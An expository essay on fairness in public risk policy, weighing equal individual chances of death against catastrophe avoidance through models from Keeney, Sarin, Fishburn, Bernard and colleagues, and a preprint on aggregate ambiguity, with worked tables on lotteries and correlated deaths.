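Broome (1982) argued in *Equity in Risk Bearing* that the utility functions of expected utility theory are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that using them had led to an invalid conclusion about risk-proneness.

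A risk-prone planner prefers independent risks to one certain death even when a lottery has already made everyone's risk equal, so the planner must be attracted by the chance that nobody dies. Someone who values equal chances refuses to condemn Ann for a different reason, which doesn't commit them to gambling on how many people die.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, say that the common judgement in favour of lotteries undermines axiomatic arguments for utilitarianism in general, not just its application to public risk.

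The algebra in Keeney's proof is correct, because equalising independent risks widens the spread in the number of deaths whatever a planner values. But it is wrong to conclude that anyone who cares about equal risks must be risk-prone about deaths. A planner who scores fairness separately from deaths still faces the wider spread, but can decide how much of it to accept.

### Two numbers that describe any two-person risk

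Peter Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) considers a society of two people, Ann and Bob, and six fairness axioms. Each axiom is about how a given number of expected deaths should be distributed over the four possible outcomes: neither dies, only Ann dies, only Bob dies, or both die. Fishburn looked for the largest sets of these axioms that a planner can hold without contradiction, first with an *ordinal* utility function, which only has to rank the options, and then with the more restrictive *von Neumann-Morgenstern* utility function, the kind Keeney's planner uses.

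Let *e* be the expected number of deaths, *g* the gap between Ann's risk and Bob's, and *q* the chance that both die. Once *e* is fixed, the values of *g* and *q* determine the probabilities of all four outcomes, so any view about fairness between Ann and Bob must be a view about *g*, *q*, or both.

A planner with an ordinal function can say that a smaller gap is better and add any attitude to joint deaths. Such a planner could want *q* low to avoid a catastrophe, want it high because a common fate seems fairer, or not care. A planner with a von Neumann-Morgenstern function who regards Ann's death and Bob's as equally bad has the expected utility

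(1 − *e* + *q*)*u*(0) + (*e* − 2*q*)*u*(1) + *q* *u*(2)

The gap *g* does not appear, so this planner can have any of the three attitudes to *q* but cannot prefer equal chances for their own sake. Counting Ann's death as worse than Bob's would make *g* appear, but then the planner would keep moving risk from Ann to Bob even after his risk exceeded hers.

Keeney's theorem assumes independence, so *q* equals (*e*² − *g*²)/4 and depends on *g*. A preference for a narrower gap can enter such a function only through that link.

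### Adding separate scores

For larger groups, a planner needs two lists, one of each person's risk and one of the probability of each possible number of deaths. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) give an example for each list in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*.

Suppose a hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with 50 people, and is equally likely to hit either. The government can afford either to protect one city completely or to halve the risk to both. The chance that 50 people die is the same under either option. Only the individual risks differ. If the government protects one city completely, people in the other face twice the risk they would if it halved the risk to both.

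In the other example, a boat with four passengers is sinking and the lifeboat is built for two. If the skipper draws lots for the two places, exactly two passengers die. If all four board, the lifeboat has an even chance of sinking and killing everyone. Each passenger's risk of death is one half either way, and only the distribution of the death toll differs.

Keeney and Winkler combined the two lists in a von Neumann-Morgenstern model with one component for the number of deaths and another for individual risks. Sarin used specific indices. For fairness after the event, he counts the pairs of people in which one lives and the other dies. With *y* deaths among *N* people there are *y*(*N* − *y*) such pairs, so one death or three deaths among four people give three pairs, and two deaths give four. Fewer pairs mean a fairer outcome. One index that fits this order averages

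((2*y* − *N*)/*N*)²

over the possible numbers of deaths. It is 1 if everyone is sure to share the same fate, and 0 if exactly half the group is sure to die. For Ann and Bob, it is simply the probability that they share a fate.

He scores fairness before the event by adding up how far each person's risk is from the average and putting a minus sign in front of the sum. This index is 0 when all risks are equal and −1 when Ann is the named victim. A third score, for deaths, is the average of −(*y*/*N*)². His total is a weighted sum of the three scores, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The last column of the table uses illustrative weights of 0.6 for deaths, 0.1 for equal outcomes and 0.3 for equal chances.

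| Case | Deaths | Equal outcomes | Equal chances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | −0.25 | 0 | −1 | −0.45 |
| Drawn lot | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Two coins | −0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.175 |
| One coin | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |

The drawn lot ranks first whenever equal chances have some weight and equal outcomes have less than a quarter of the weight given to deaths. If equal outcomes have more than a quarter of that weight, the one coin ranks first and the drawn lot ranks below the two coins.

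### Why fairness of chances resists averaging

Sarin's total looks like an expected utility, but he insists that the planner must not average it over uncertain events. Averaging would score a coin toss between condemning Ann and condemning Bob no higher than condemning either one for certain. Scoring the toss directly gives a higher number, so the planner would have two scores for the same policy.

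Keeney and Winkler's approach of judging whole strategies avoids this if the planner never splits a strategy into parts and averages them. Sarin shows that a problem can remain even when the planner works out everyone's overall risk first.

Suppose a planner assigns a fairness score of 1 when Ann and Bob each have a 0.5 risk of death, and 0 when Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to live. The planner wants to score a policy that gives Ann a risk of 0.6 and Bob a risk of 0.4. Under the standard method, the score is the probability *x* at which the planner would be indifferent between this policy and a gamble with probability *x* of equal risks and 1 − *x* of certain death for Ann alone. But a gamble with *x* = 0.8 gives Ann an overall risk of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and Bob 0.4. These are the same risks as under the policy, so the score has to be 0.8.

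This measure sets in advance how much the planner minds a small gap in risk. If the planner instead measures unfairness by the sum of squared risks, the same risks of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.96 because they are close to equal. Sarin thinks feelings about equal chances will differ between contexts, and so uses a *value function*, which only ranks complete options.

### Deaths and equal outcomes as one curve

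The index for equal outcomes depends only on the number of deaths, so adding it to a score for deaths produces another function of the number of deaths. In Sarin's example, let *a* be the weight on deaths and *b* the weight on equal outcomes. The two terms together are a constant, plus a term proportional to *y*, plus

(4*b* − *a*) × (*y*/*N*)²

The combined function is concave when *b* is less than a quarter of *a*, so the planner avoids catastrophes, and convex when it is more, so the planner favours a common fate. The ranking in the table therefore reverses at *b* = *a*/4, and this threshold is the same for a population of any size.

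Many different pairs of weights therefore give the same ranking of policies with equal expected deaths. For example, a weight of 0.6 on deaths and 0.1 on equal outcomes ranks these policies the same way as a weight of 0.2 on deaths and none on equal outcomes. The two differ only by a term proportional to *y*, which makes no difference when expected deaths are equal. We therefore cannot tell from choices between these policies whether someone cares a little about big disasters, or cares a lot about them and also dislikes unequal outcomes.

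Adding a score for equal outcomes to a score for deaths can count unfairness twice. When an analyst asks officials how bad various death tolls are, they may already judge one death among two people to be especially bad because it is unfair to the victim. The risk of double counting is much smaller with a score for equal chances, because no function of the number of deaths can show how equally people shared the risk of dying.

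### A small model that ranks the drawn lot first

Two terms are therefore enough for a simple model. One penalises large death tolls and the other penalises concentrated risk:

score = −(average of *d*²) − *w*(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Here *d* is the number of deaths, and *w* is the weight on fairness. For a given expected number of deaths, the sum of squared risks is smallest when everyone faces the same risk. With *w* = 1.5, the four cases score as follows.

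| Case | Average of *d*² | Sum of squared risks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Drawn lot | 1 | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| Two coins | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| One coin | 2 | 0.5 | −2.75 |

The drawn lot ranks first for any positive *w* because it has the lowest figure in both columns. The weight affects only the order of the other three options. If *w* is above 1, the planner prefers two coins to condemning Ann, and if it is above 2, the planner prefers even one coin to condemning her.

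Any *w* between 1 and 2 also satisfies both of the conditions that Keeney proved incompatible, in a population of any size. When deaths are independent, the average of *d*² is *e* + *e*² minus the sum of squared risks. The score is then

−*e* − *e*² − (*w* − 1)(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

With *w* above 1, every equalising transfer raises this score.

For catastrophe avoidance, take an accident that would kill *x* particular people and has *e* expected deaths, so that its probability is *e*/*x*. The total penalty is *ex* + *we*²/*x*. Replacing it with a rarer accident that would kill a larger number, *y*, changes the penalty by

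*e*(*y* − *x*)(1 − *we*/(*xy*))

A probability cannot exceed 1, so *e* is at most *x* and *y* is at least 2. Whenever *w* is below 2, the last bracket is therefore positive and the planner prefers the smaller, likelier accident. The contradiction in Keeney's theorem disappears once the planner's score can depend on who bears the risk as well as on how many die.

Giving weight to fairness can still lead to more expected deaths here. With *w* = 1.5, the planner would accept independent risks of up to about 53% each for Ann and Bob rather than certain death for Ann alone, or about 1.07 expected deaths instead of 1. Without the fairness term, the limit is about 37% each. The planner also has to evaluate the whole procedure and accept the result of a fair lottery after Ann loses it, as supporters of equal chances already concede.

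### How many people someone dies with

A model with these two terms uses only the two lists, each person's risk of death and the probability of each death toll. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) identified the condition under which these lists are enough to compare policies. Suppose two groups of the same size could each die alongside different sets of other people. The planner makes the first group slightly less likely to die with some people and slightly more likely to die with others, and makes the opposite change for the second group. No individual's risk changes, and neither does the probability of any death toll, so the model scores both options the same.

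Fishburn and Straffin's axiom requires the planner to be indifferent to every such swap. They proved that a planner with a complete, consistent and continuous ranking accepts this axiom if and only if the ranking depends only on the two lists. A full description of the risk to ten people needs 1,023 probabilities, one for all but one of the possible sets of victims, while the two lists need only 19 numbers. With two people, both methods need three numbers, so cases involving only Ann and Bob cannot show what the lists leave out.

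Gajdos and colleagues object that the lists leave out how many others a person dies with. In their example, a factory runs four shifts. Each shift has a one-in-eight chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident can happen. Carl works shifts 1 and 2, Dora works shift 3 and Emil works shift 4. (The names are added here.) The manager must choose which two shifts Fay and Gus, who always work together, will work.

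| Fay and Gus's shifts | Carl dies alone | Dora dies alone | Emil dies alone | Carl dies with the pair | Dora dies with the pair | Emil dies with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

In every row, Carl, Fay and Gus each have a one-in-four risk, and Dora and Emil each have a one-in-eight risk. The chances of no deaths, one death and three deaths are also the same in every row, at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A planner who accepts Fishburn and Straffin's axiom must therefore be indifferent between the three rotas.

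Gajdos and colleagues prefer that Fay and Gus work shifts 2 and 3. If the pair work shifts 3 and 4, Carl bears the entire risk of dying alone, whereas shifts 2 and 3 split that risk between Carl and Emil. If they work shifts 1 and 2, Carl bears the entire risk of dying with them, whereas shifts 2 and 3 split that risk between Carl and Dora. The choice between the other two rotas depends on how much worse it is to die alone than in company.

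They therefore weaken the axiom, so that the planner must be indifferent to a swap only when the groups of companions are the same size. The planner then needs to know each person's probability of dying in a group of exactly one, two, three and so on, which takes 91 numbers for ten people. Their model adds a third component to the scores for individual risks and death tolls. It scores how evenly people share the risk of dying in a group of each size, multiplies each score by a weight for that size, and adds up the results.

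The strength of the objection depends on whether dying alone is a burden. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that death may be easier to face in company, so soldiers might do better to patrol a dangerous area together even if individual risks and the chances of each death toll were the same as for separate patrols. If Carl dreads dying alone, he bears a burden beyond his one-in-four risk of death, and sharing out that burden is a matter of fairness. If none of the workers minds, it is hard to see what changing the rota would equalise. The planner could also count the dread as part of each person's well-being and keep a simpler rule.

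### How deaths fall across families and neighbourhoods

Both axioms assume that people differ only in their exposure to risk. Suppose instead that four people belong to two families of two, and exactly two of them will die. Under the first policy, one coin toss decides which family dies. Under the second, one coin toss decides whether the first or the second member of each family dies. Under both policies, each person's risk is one half, each family expects to lose one member, and everyone who dies does so with exactly one other person. None of the scores so far distinguishes the policies, even though the first is certain to kill a whole family.

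Fishburn and Straffin noticed this kind of concern, and Fishburn and Sarin (1991) developed it formally in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*. *Dispersive equity* concerns how deaths fall across groups such as families or neighbourhoods, and leaves aside how bad a given number of deaths is. Fishburn and Sarin distinguish it from individual risk equity, group risk equity and social outcome equity. The policies in the example are equal in individual and group risk but differ in dispersion.

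The formal theory does not settle whether deaths should be spread across groups or concentrated within them. A government that wants every village to survive would spread them, and so would anyone worried that a couple's children could lose both parents. Schelling's family, who would rather fly together than leave some members to mourn the rest, would want to live or die together. Both preferences are reasonable, and a planner who gives dispersion the same weight for every kind of group will get one of these cases wrong.

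Groups also differ in how much they benefit from a hazard, and a planner who looks only at deaths would miss any unfairness this causes. *Fairness and social risk II* (1997) defines fairness in terms of envy among individuals and groups, taking into account their benefits as well as their risks. Under this definition, a higher risk need not be unfair if the people who bear it would not swap places with anyone else.

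### Choosing weights and measures

Separate scores leave the planner to decide how much each one counts, and seemingly neutral weights can give terrible results. With a weight of one third on each of Sarin's three scores, the certain death of both Ann and Bob scores 0, while drawing lots for one to die scores about −0.08. The planner would therefore rather kill both, because on his indices the death of everyone counts as perfectly equal in both outcome and chances. The planner even prefers killing both to condemning Ann alone whenever the weight on deaths is below 4/7.

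A different measure of fairness can remove this fault. The small model penalises squared risks rather than gaps between risks, so raising anyone's risk always makes its fairness term worse. The planner therefore never harms Bob to make his prospects match Ann's.

But that measure gives very little weight to unfairness when the risks are small. In the two layouts based on the HSA's example, the neighbours' risks are only one in a million or ten in a million. The squares of these numbers are so small that the planner would need a *w* of about 12 million to choose the layout that shares the risk. If the planner measured unfairness by the total distance from the average risk, as Sarin does, a *w* of about 60 would be enough. Both measures rank equal risks as the fairest, but the complaint of the 12 neighbours who bear ten times the average risk would count for almost nothing on the first measure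 and a fair amount on the second.

Sarin suggests setting the trade-off by asking how many deaths, with equal risks for everyone, would be as bad as each policy under review. This turns an abstract weight into a question that an official can answer and a citizen can challenge. But the answer for Ann and Bob may not apply to risks of one in a million, so the planner may have to ask again for each kind of hazard.

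The scores also overlap. Fishburn and Sarin describe their four kinds of equity as distinct but not independent, and a policy that changes individual risks will usually change group risks and the distribution of the death toll as well. A planner who sets each weight separately can therefore reward the same improvement several times.

More scores also make it easier to justify a decision after making it. With separate weights for deaths, equal chances, dying together and dispersion, a planner can find a combination that recommends almost any policy. Keeney's planner, with one curve, has much less room to do this. A planner who uses separate scores can guard against the problem by publishing the weights beforehand and keeping them for every case of the same kind. Anyone who disagrees can then see whether the dispute is about the value of equal chances or the fear of a disaster.

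## What happens to the conflict when deaths are correlated

A planner who scores equal chances separately from deaths still needs to know how much equalising risks increases the danger of a large death toll. If deaths are independent, as Keeney assumed, equalising risks always makes the number of deaths more variable, though only slightly when the risks are small. But floods, epidemics and factory explosions kill people through a common cause, so deaths are often not independent in the disasters that worry a catastrophe-averse planner.

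In 2018, Bernard and colleagues showed that the conflict sometimes disappears when the planner knows how people's deaths are linked. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, a 2026 preprint by Jose Blanchet, Yang Liu, Tiantian Mao and Ruodu Wang, shows that the conflict returns in a stronger form when the planner knows each person's risk but not how the deaths are linked.

### Two people whose deaths are linked

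Let two people face risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their deaths. The chance that both die is

*q* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the chance that both people die if the deaths are independent, and the second adjusts it for correlation. If the individual risks stay fixed, so does the expected number of deaths. Raising *q* by one percentage point then raises the chance of no deaths by one point and lowers the chance of exactly one death by two.

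Bernard and colleagues prove that, when two people's individual risks of death are fixed, a higher correlation between their deaths always means a higher chance that both die, a larger variance in the number of deaths and a more catastrophic distribution, and vice versa. A planner with a concave utility function therefore prefers the lowest possible correlation.

Suppose the two people in the earlier example are Hana, whose risk of death is 1/2, and Ivo, whose risk is 1/4. If their risks are independent, the chance that both die is 1/8 and the chance that both live is 3/8. If Ivo dies only when Hana does, those chances rise to 1/4 and 1/2. If they never die together, exactly one of them dies with probability 3/4.

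These two extremes limit the correlation to between −0.58 and 0.58. It cannot reach 1 because Hana's higher risk means she sometimes dies when Ivo lives. The correlation can take every value from −1 to 1 only when both risks are 1/2, as they are for Ann and Bob after any fair toss.

When risks are small, deaths can be only very weakly negatively correlated. If two people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, the correlation between their deaths can be as high as 1 but no lower than about minus one in a million. Even if their deaths were independent, they would almost never die together, so a planner gains almost nothing by making a double death impossible.

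### How much correlation equality can bear

Suppose a policy moves a probability δ from the person at higher risk to the other and also changes the correlation from ρ to ρ′. Bernard and colleagues show that the new distribution is more catastrophic if ρ′ is above a critical level ρ*, and less catastrophic if it is below:

ρ* = [ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) − δ(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − δ)] / √((*p*₁ − δ)(1 − *p*₁ + δ)(*p*₂ + δ)(1 − *p*₂ − δ))

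At the critical correlation, the chance of a double death is the same as before the transfer. The term δ(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − δ) is the amount by which the transfer raises the product of the two risks, as in Keeney's proof, so the new correlation has to be low enough to cancel this increase.

If Hana's and Ivo's risks become 3/8 each, δ is 1/8. Their deaths were independent, so the numerator of the formula is −1/64. The denominator is 15/64, which makes the critical correlation −1/15. Bernard and colleagues give this as −0.066 and compare it with correlations of −0.6 and 1.

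| Risks | Correlation | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one death | Chance of two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3/8 each | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3/8 each | −1/15 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3/8 each | 0 | 0.391 | 0.469 | 0.141 |
| 3/8 each | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |

When the correlation between deaths is −0.6, equalising the risks makes the distribution of deaths less catastrophic, so a planner can achieve both of Keeney's aims at once. When the correlation is −1/15, equalising the risks doesn't change the distribution, and when it is 1, equalising them triples the chance of a double death.

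The −1/15 case can arise with eight equally likely scenarios. At first, Hana dies alone in three of them, Ivo dies alone in one, both die in one, and nobody dies in three. If Ivo instead of Hana dies in one of the scenarios where she dies alone, each of them dies in three of the eight scenarios, and the number of deaths in every scenario stays the same.

The transfer can never make the distribution less catastrophic in any of the following situations:

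- The correlation stays the same or rises.
- The two deaths were already as negatively linked as their risks allowed.
- The deaths end up as positively linked as the new risks allow.
- One of the two people was certain to die, or completely safe, before the transfer.

The last of these covers Ann as the named victim, a case that drawing lots can match but no transfer can improve on.

If deaths start out independent, a planner can equalise risks without making the distribution of deaths more catastrophic only by making the deaths negatively correlated, so that one person's death makes the other's less likely. Lotteries have this effect, but few natural hazards do.

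It is easier to equalise risks without making a double death more likely when the deaths are already positively correlated. Suppose Hana and Ivo work in the same building, and Ivo dies only when Hana does. If a policy gives each of them a risk of 3/8, the critical correlation is 7/15, or about 0.47, and any lower correlation makes a double death less likely than before. A planner who equalised their hours and moved them into separate buildings could therefore reduce the chance of a double death even if their deaths remained fairly correlated. But equalising risks can also increase correlation. Bernard and colleagues mention a car navigation system that would even out drivers' accident risks but could expose them all to the same software fault.

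### Larger groups

With more than two people, the planner can still identify the most and least catastrophic distributions. In the most catastrophic, the deaths are nested, so that a person at lower risk dies only if everyone at higher risk does. In the least catastrophic, the number of deaths always equals the expected number if that is whole, and otherwise is one of the two whole numbers on either side of it.

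Bernard and colleagues prove that this minimum is always achievable. Draw a circle with a circumference of 1 and mark an arc on it for each person, with a length equal to their risk of death. Start each arc where the last one ended, going round again if necessary. Then pick a random point on the circle, and everyone whose arc covers it dies. Each person dies with a probability equal to their risk, and the number of deaths varies by at most one.

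For three people with risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, expected deaths are 1.25. The circle gives one death with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, a variance of 3/16. If the deaths are nested, there is a 1/4 chance that all three die and a 1/2 chance that nobody dies. The variance is then 27/16, nine times as large.

Between these extremes, the equivalence that holds for two people breaks down. Bernard and colleagues compare two distributions for three people, each with 1.8 expected deaths:

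- One death has a probability of 0.6, and three deaths have a probability of 0.4.
- No deaths have a probability of 0.2, two deaths 0.6, and three deaths 0.2.

The probability that all three people die is twice as high in the first distribution as in the second, but the probability that at least two die is only 0.4, compared with 0.8 in the second. A planner who minds every death after the first prefers the first distribution, while a planner who minds only the third death prefers the second. Both planners have concave utility functions, so neither distribution is more catastrophic than the other.

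The correlations between pairs of deaths don't determine whether the conflict arises either. In another example from Bernard and colleagues, three people face risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a policy equalises the first two so that everyone's risk is 1/2. Any two deaths are uncorrelated before and after the transfer.

| Risks | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one death | Chance of two deaths | Chance of three deaths |
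|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 each | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

After the transfer, either nobody dies or exactly two people do, with each of the three pairs equally likely. One person's fate gives no information about another's, but any two people's fates together determine the third's. The transfer removes any chance that all three die, so a planner who minds only the third death prefers it. That planner has concave utility, and if Keeney's theorem applied here, every such planner would oppose the transfer or be indifferent to it. The theorem therefore requires full independence, not just zero correlation.

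A weaker version of the conflict remains if all pairs of deaths remain uncorrelated. An equalising transfer of risk then always increases the variance of the number of deaths, in this example from 5/8 to 3/4, so a planner who measures harm by the square of the number of deaths would still oppose it.

The two-person formula applies to a larger group if the transfer changes only the chances that Hana dies alone, that Ivo dies alone, that the two of them die without anyone else, and that nobody dies. Most real policies would change more than this. A transfer between two people can change the variance of their combined deaths by at most 2, but a change in how everyone else's deaths are linked can change the variance of total deaths by an amount that grows with the square of the population. Bernard and colleagues conclude that without some restriction on these links, nobody can predict whether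 a transfer in a large population will make the number of deaths more variable.

### Sharing risk when nobody knows the link

One person's risk can be estimated from records of past deaths, but estimating how thousands of people's deaths are correlated requires records of disasters, which are rare. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* therefore makes no assumption about the correlation and considers every distribution of the number of deaths that is possible given the individual risks. The paper calls the planner's uncertainty about which distribution is correct *aggregate ambiguity*. One situation has more aggregate ambiguity than another if its set of possible distributions contains the other's.

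If either Ann or Bob is named as the victim and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If the planner knows only that each has a 1/2 risk of dying, the chance that both die can be anything from 0, when a lot is drawn to choose one of them, to 1/2, when one coin decides for both. It is 1/4 when each has a separate coin.

The same applies to protecting buildings from an earthquake. If a city spends its whole budget making two of three buildings safe, and the third is sure to collapse, it will lose exactly one. If it divides the budget so that each building has a one-in-three chance of collapsing, it may still lose exactly one, or it may face a one-in-three chance of losing all three, depending on how the collapses are correlated.

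The main theorem of *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* is that, of two ways of sharing the same number of expected deaths, one is at least as equal as the other if and only if it allows every distribution of the death toll that the other allows. One allocation is at least as equal as a second if equalising transfers of risk can turn the second into the first, apart from swapping people's names. Some allocations can't be ranked this way. For example, individual risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 are neither more nor less equal than risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and each allocation allows distributions that the other rules out.

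With two people, the result follows from the limits on correlation. The chance that both die is at most the lower of their two risks. The minimum is zero, or expected deaths minus one if more than one death is expected. Equalising the risks raises the lower one but leaves expected deaths unchanged, so the maximum chance of a double death rises and the minimum stays the same. For Hana and Ivo, the possible range widens from between 0 and 1/4 to between 0 and 3/8.

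### Why more equality allows more distributions

One half of the proof uses a fair coin toss to decide whether Hana and Ivo swap places. However their deaths are linked, each now has a risk of 3/8, the average of 1/2 and 1/4. Swapping them doesn't change the number of deaths, so any distribution of that number that was possible with unequal risks is still possible with equal ones.

To transfer a smaller amount of risk δ, the planner swaps the two people with probability δ/(*p*₁ − *p*₂). In larger groups, Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that a suitable random shuffle of the group can produce any more equal allocation.

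Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already proved this half for losses of any kind in *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation*. They were studying how much capital a bank or insurer should hold when it knows the distribution of each loss but not how the losses depend on each other. In one of their examples, changing the probabilities of two events from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.35 and 0.65 raises the highest possible chance that both happen from 20% to 35%.

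The other half of the proof uses the most catastrophic case. One random number between 0 and 1 is drawn, and each person dies if it falls below their risk. At least two people die exactly when the person with the second-highest risk does, at least three die exactly when the person with the third-highest does, and so on. The expected number of deaths beyond the first is the sum of everyone's risks except the highest, and the expected number beyond the second leaves out the highest two. No other correlation between the deaths can make these figures larger.

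Suppose a second allocation allows every distribution that the first does, including this one. If we leave out the highest risk from each allocation, or the highest two, and so on, the second's remaining risks must add up to at least as much as the first's. Since expected deaths are the same, the most exposed people bear no more of the total risk than in the first allocation, so the second is at least as equal.

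The work is still a preprint, so its proofs may not have been peer reviewed. But the shuffling half matches a published result, and the other half is short enough to check by hand. The theorem holds for any way of adding up losses that treats everyone alike, not only for the number of deaths.

### Planners who expect the worst or the best

A larger set of possible distributions may include better outcomes as well as worse ones, so planners won't necessarily object to it. To find out when they would, the preprint uses a rule called *α-maxmin*. The planner calculates a policy's expected utility under the worst possible link between deaths and under the best. The policy's score is α times the worst figure plus (1 − α) times the best, so a planner with α = 1 considers only the worst case and one with α = 0 considers only the best.

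Under the earlier concave function, condemning Ann scores 0.7, the score for one death. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 risk of death and the planner doesn't know how their deaths are correlated. The best case is a drawn lot in which exactly one of them dies, which scores 0.7. The worst is a single coin flip that kills both or neither, which scores 0.5. If the planner gives the worst case weight α and the best case weight 1 − α, the total is 0.7 − 0.2α, so the planner prefers to condemn Ann whenever α is above 0.

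Under the convex function, in which one death scores 0.3, the best and worst cases swap. Condemning Ann scores 0.3 and equal risks score 0.5 − 0.2α, so the planner prefers equal risks unless α is 1, when the two options tie.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* proves that these results hold in general:

- The planner never prefers a less equal allocation if and only if α is 0 or utility is convex.
- The planner never prefers an allocation with more aggregate ambiguity if and only if α is 1 or utility is concave.
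- The planner satisfies both conditions only by being indifferent between all allocations with the same expected deaths.

Indifference arises only when utility is linear, convex with α = 1, or concave with α = 0. A catastrophe-averse planner can therefore accept every equalising transfer only by always assuming the best possible link between deaths. Even then, the planner sees no benefit in equality, because utility still depends only on the number of deaths.

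A three-person example shows how much expected utility the planner loses by making risks more equal. The three people's risks of death start at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and move towards 0.5 each. The planner's utility is minus the square of the number of deaths. The middle row of the table shows independent deaths for comparison.

| Link between deaths | Risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Risks of 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
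| Best possible | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Independent | −2.68 | −3 |
| Worst possible | −2.9 | −4.5 |

In the best case, one or two people die, with equal probability, and the score does not depend on how the risk is shared. In the worst case, unequal risks give a 10% chance that all three people die, a 40% chance that two die and a 40% chance that one dies, while equal risks give a 50% chance that all three die. Full equality worsens the score by 1.6 in the worst case, compared with 0.32 if deaths are independent.

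The preprint also shows how a planner who assumes the worst might compromise by adding a penalty for inequality, equal to a weight λ times the sum of the squared differences between each person's risk and the average. With this utility function and an average risk of 0.5, the best choice is to set the risks at 0.5 − 1/λ, 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/λ, provided λ is at least 2. If λ is 10, the risks are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. No finite weight makes the planner choose perfect equality, because when the risks are nearly equal, each small step toward equality still raises the worst-case harm at a constant rate but hardly reduces the penalty.

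These results depend on what the planner counts as a loss. Suppose the planner cares only about whether anyone dies. The probability of this is at least the highest individual risk and can be as high as the sum of the risks, capped at 1. Equalising the risks lowers the minimum and leaves the maximum unchanged, so this planner never objects to equality, whatever the value of α.

A planner who only wants someone to survive, as with the last members of an endangered species, has the opposite attitude. The chance that everyone dies can be no higher than the lowest individual risk, and equalising the risks raises that limit. This planner sees an advantage in condemning Ann because doing so guarantees that Bob lives.

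The choice of the α-maxmin rule also matters. In the *smooth ambiguity model*, another standard approach, the planner assigns a probability to each possible distribution. The planner then can't rank two policies just by knowing that one policy's set of distributions contains the other's, and must also judge how likely each distribution is under each policy. A planner who thinks the worst-case link between deaths is very unlikely could therefore accept equal risks that an α-maxmin planner would reject.

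### Choosing the link or fearing it

The two studies agree on the mathematical result that equalising risks leaves the least catastrophic distribution of deaths unchanged and makes the most catastrophic one worse. Whether this should worry the planner depends on who controls how the deaths are correlated.

If the planner controls the correlation between deaths, equality need not make a disaster more likely. The planner could carry out the swap in the proof as a lottery. If Hana and Ivo have jobs with different risks, the planner can toss a coin to decide who does which. This makes their risks equal without changing the distribution of the death toll. The correlation between their deaths becomes −1/15, which is Bernard and colleagues' critical correlation. In general, swapping two people by lot produces the critical correlation.

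Engineers can sometimes create a similar link without a lottery. In the example based on the HSA's guidance, one plant layout could kill all 120 neighbours and the other only 12. Suppose a third layout divides the hazardous material among 120 small tanks. Each tank has a one-in-a-million chance of killing only the household member nearest to it, and the whole site shuts down as soon as one fails. Every neighbour still faces a one-in-a-million risk, but at most one can die. This layout shares risk as equally as the first and could kill fewer people than either, so the planner doesn't have to choose between equality and avoiding a disaster.

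A lottery works only for risks that people can swap, such as dangerous jobs or places in a lifeboat. A planner can't easily swap people's ages, illnesses or homes.

If a planner has no control over how deaths are linked and no information about it, it is natural to guard against the worst case, and sharing risk equally can make that case much worse. But planners usually know something about the link, and Chen and colleagues concede that assuming a completely unknown dependence is sometimes unrealistic. A regulator, for instance, usually knows whether a single explosion could reach every house.

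Knowing even roughly how correlated the deaths are changes the comparison. Suppose the planner knows that the correlation between Hana's and Ivo's deaths is between 0 and 0.1, whether or not their risks are equal. The chance that both die is then between 0.125 and 0.147 if their risks are 1/2 and 1/4, and between 0.141 and 0.164 if each has a risk of 3/8. Equalizing the risks raises the maximum chance that both die by less than two percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when the planner knows nothing about the correlation.

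But the floor rises as well, because ruling out negative correlation also rules out the lottery. Equal risks now do slightly worse even in the best case, and they no longer allow every distribution that unequal risks do. The preprint's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to a planner with partial information, and the preprint leaves open for which kinds of partial information it would still hold.

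The theorem also assumes that the planner knows each person's risk exactly and distributes risk itself rather than money for safety. A more general version covers safety budgets, but only if each additional unit of protection does at least as much good as the one before. This may be true of vaccination near the threshold for herd immunity. Where returns diminish, as they often do, spreading the money more evenly would also reduce expected deaths, and that gain could outweigh the added uncertainty.

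### Why the link matters more than the sharing

For the small risks that regulators usually deal with, a slight positive correlation between deaths raises the chance of multiple deaths far more than equalising risks does. Suppose two people face independent risks of 19 in a million and 1 in a million, and a policy changes each person's risk to 10 in a million. If their deaths remain independent, the chance that both die rises from 19 in a trillion to 100 in a trillion. If the policy also creates a correlation of 0.01 between their deaths, the chance rises to about 100,000 in a trillion, an increase more than 1,200 times as large as the one from equalising alone.

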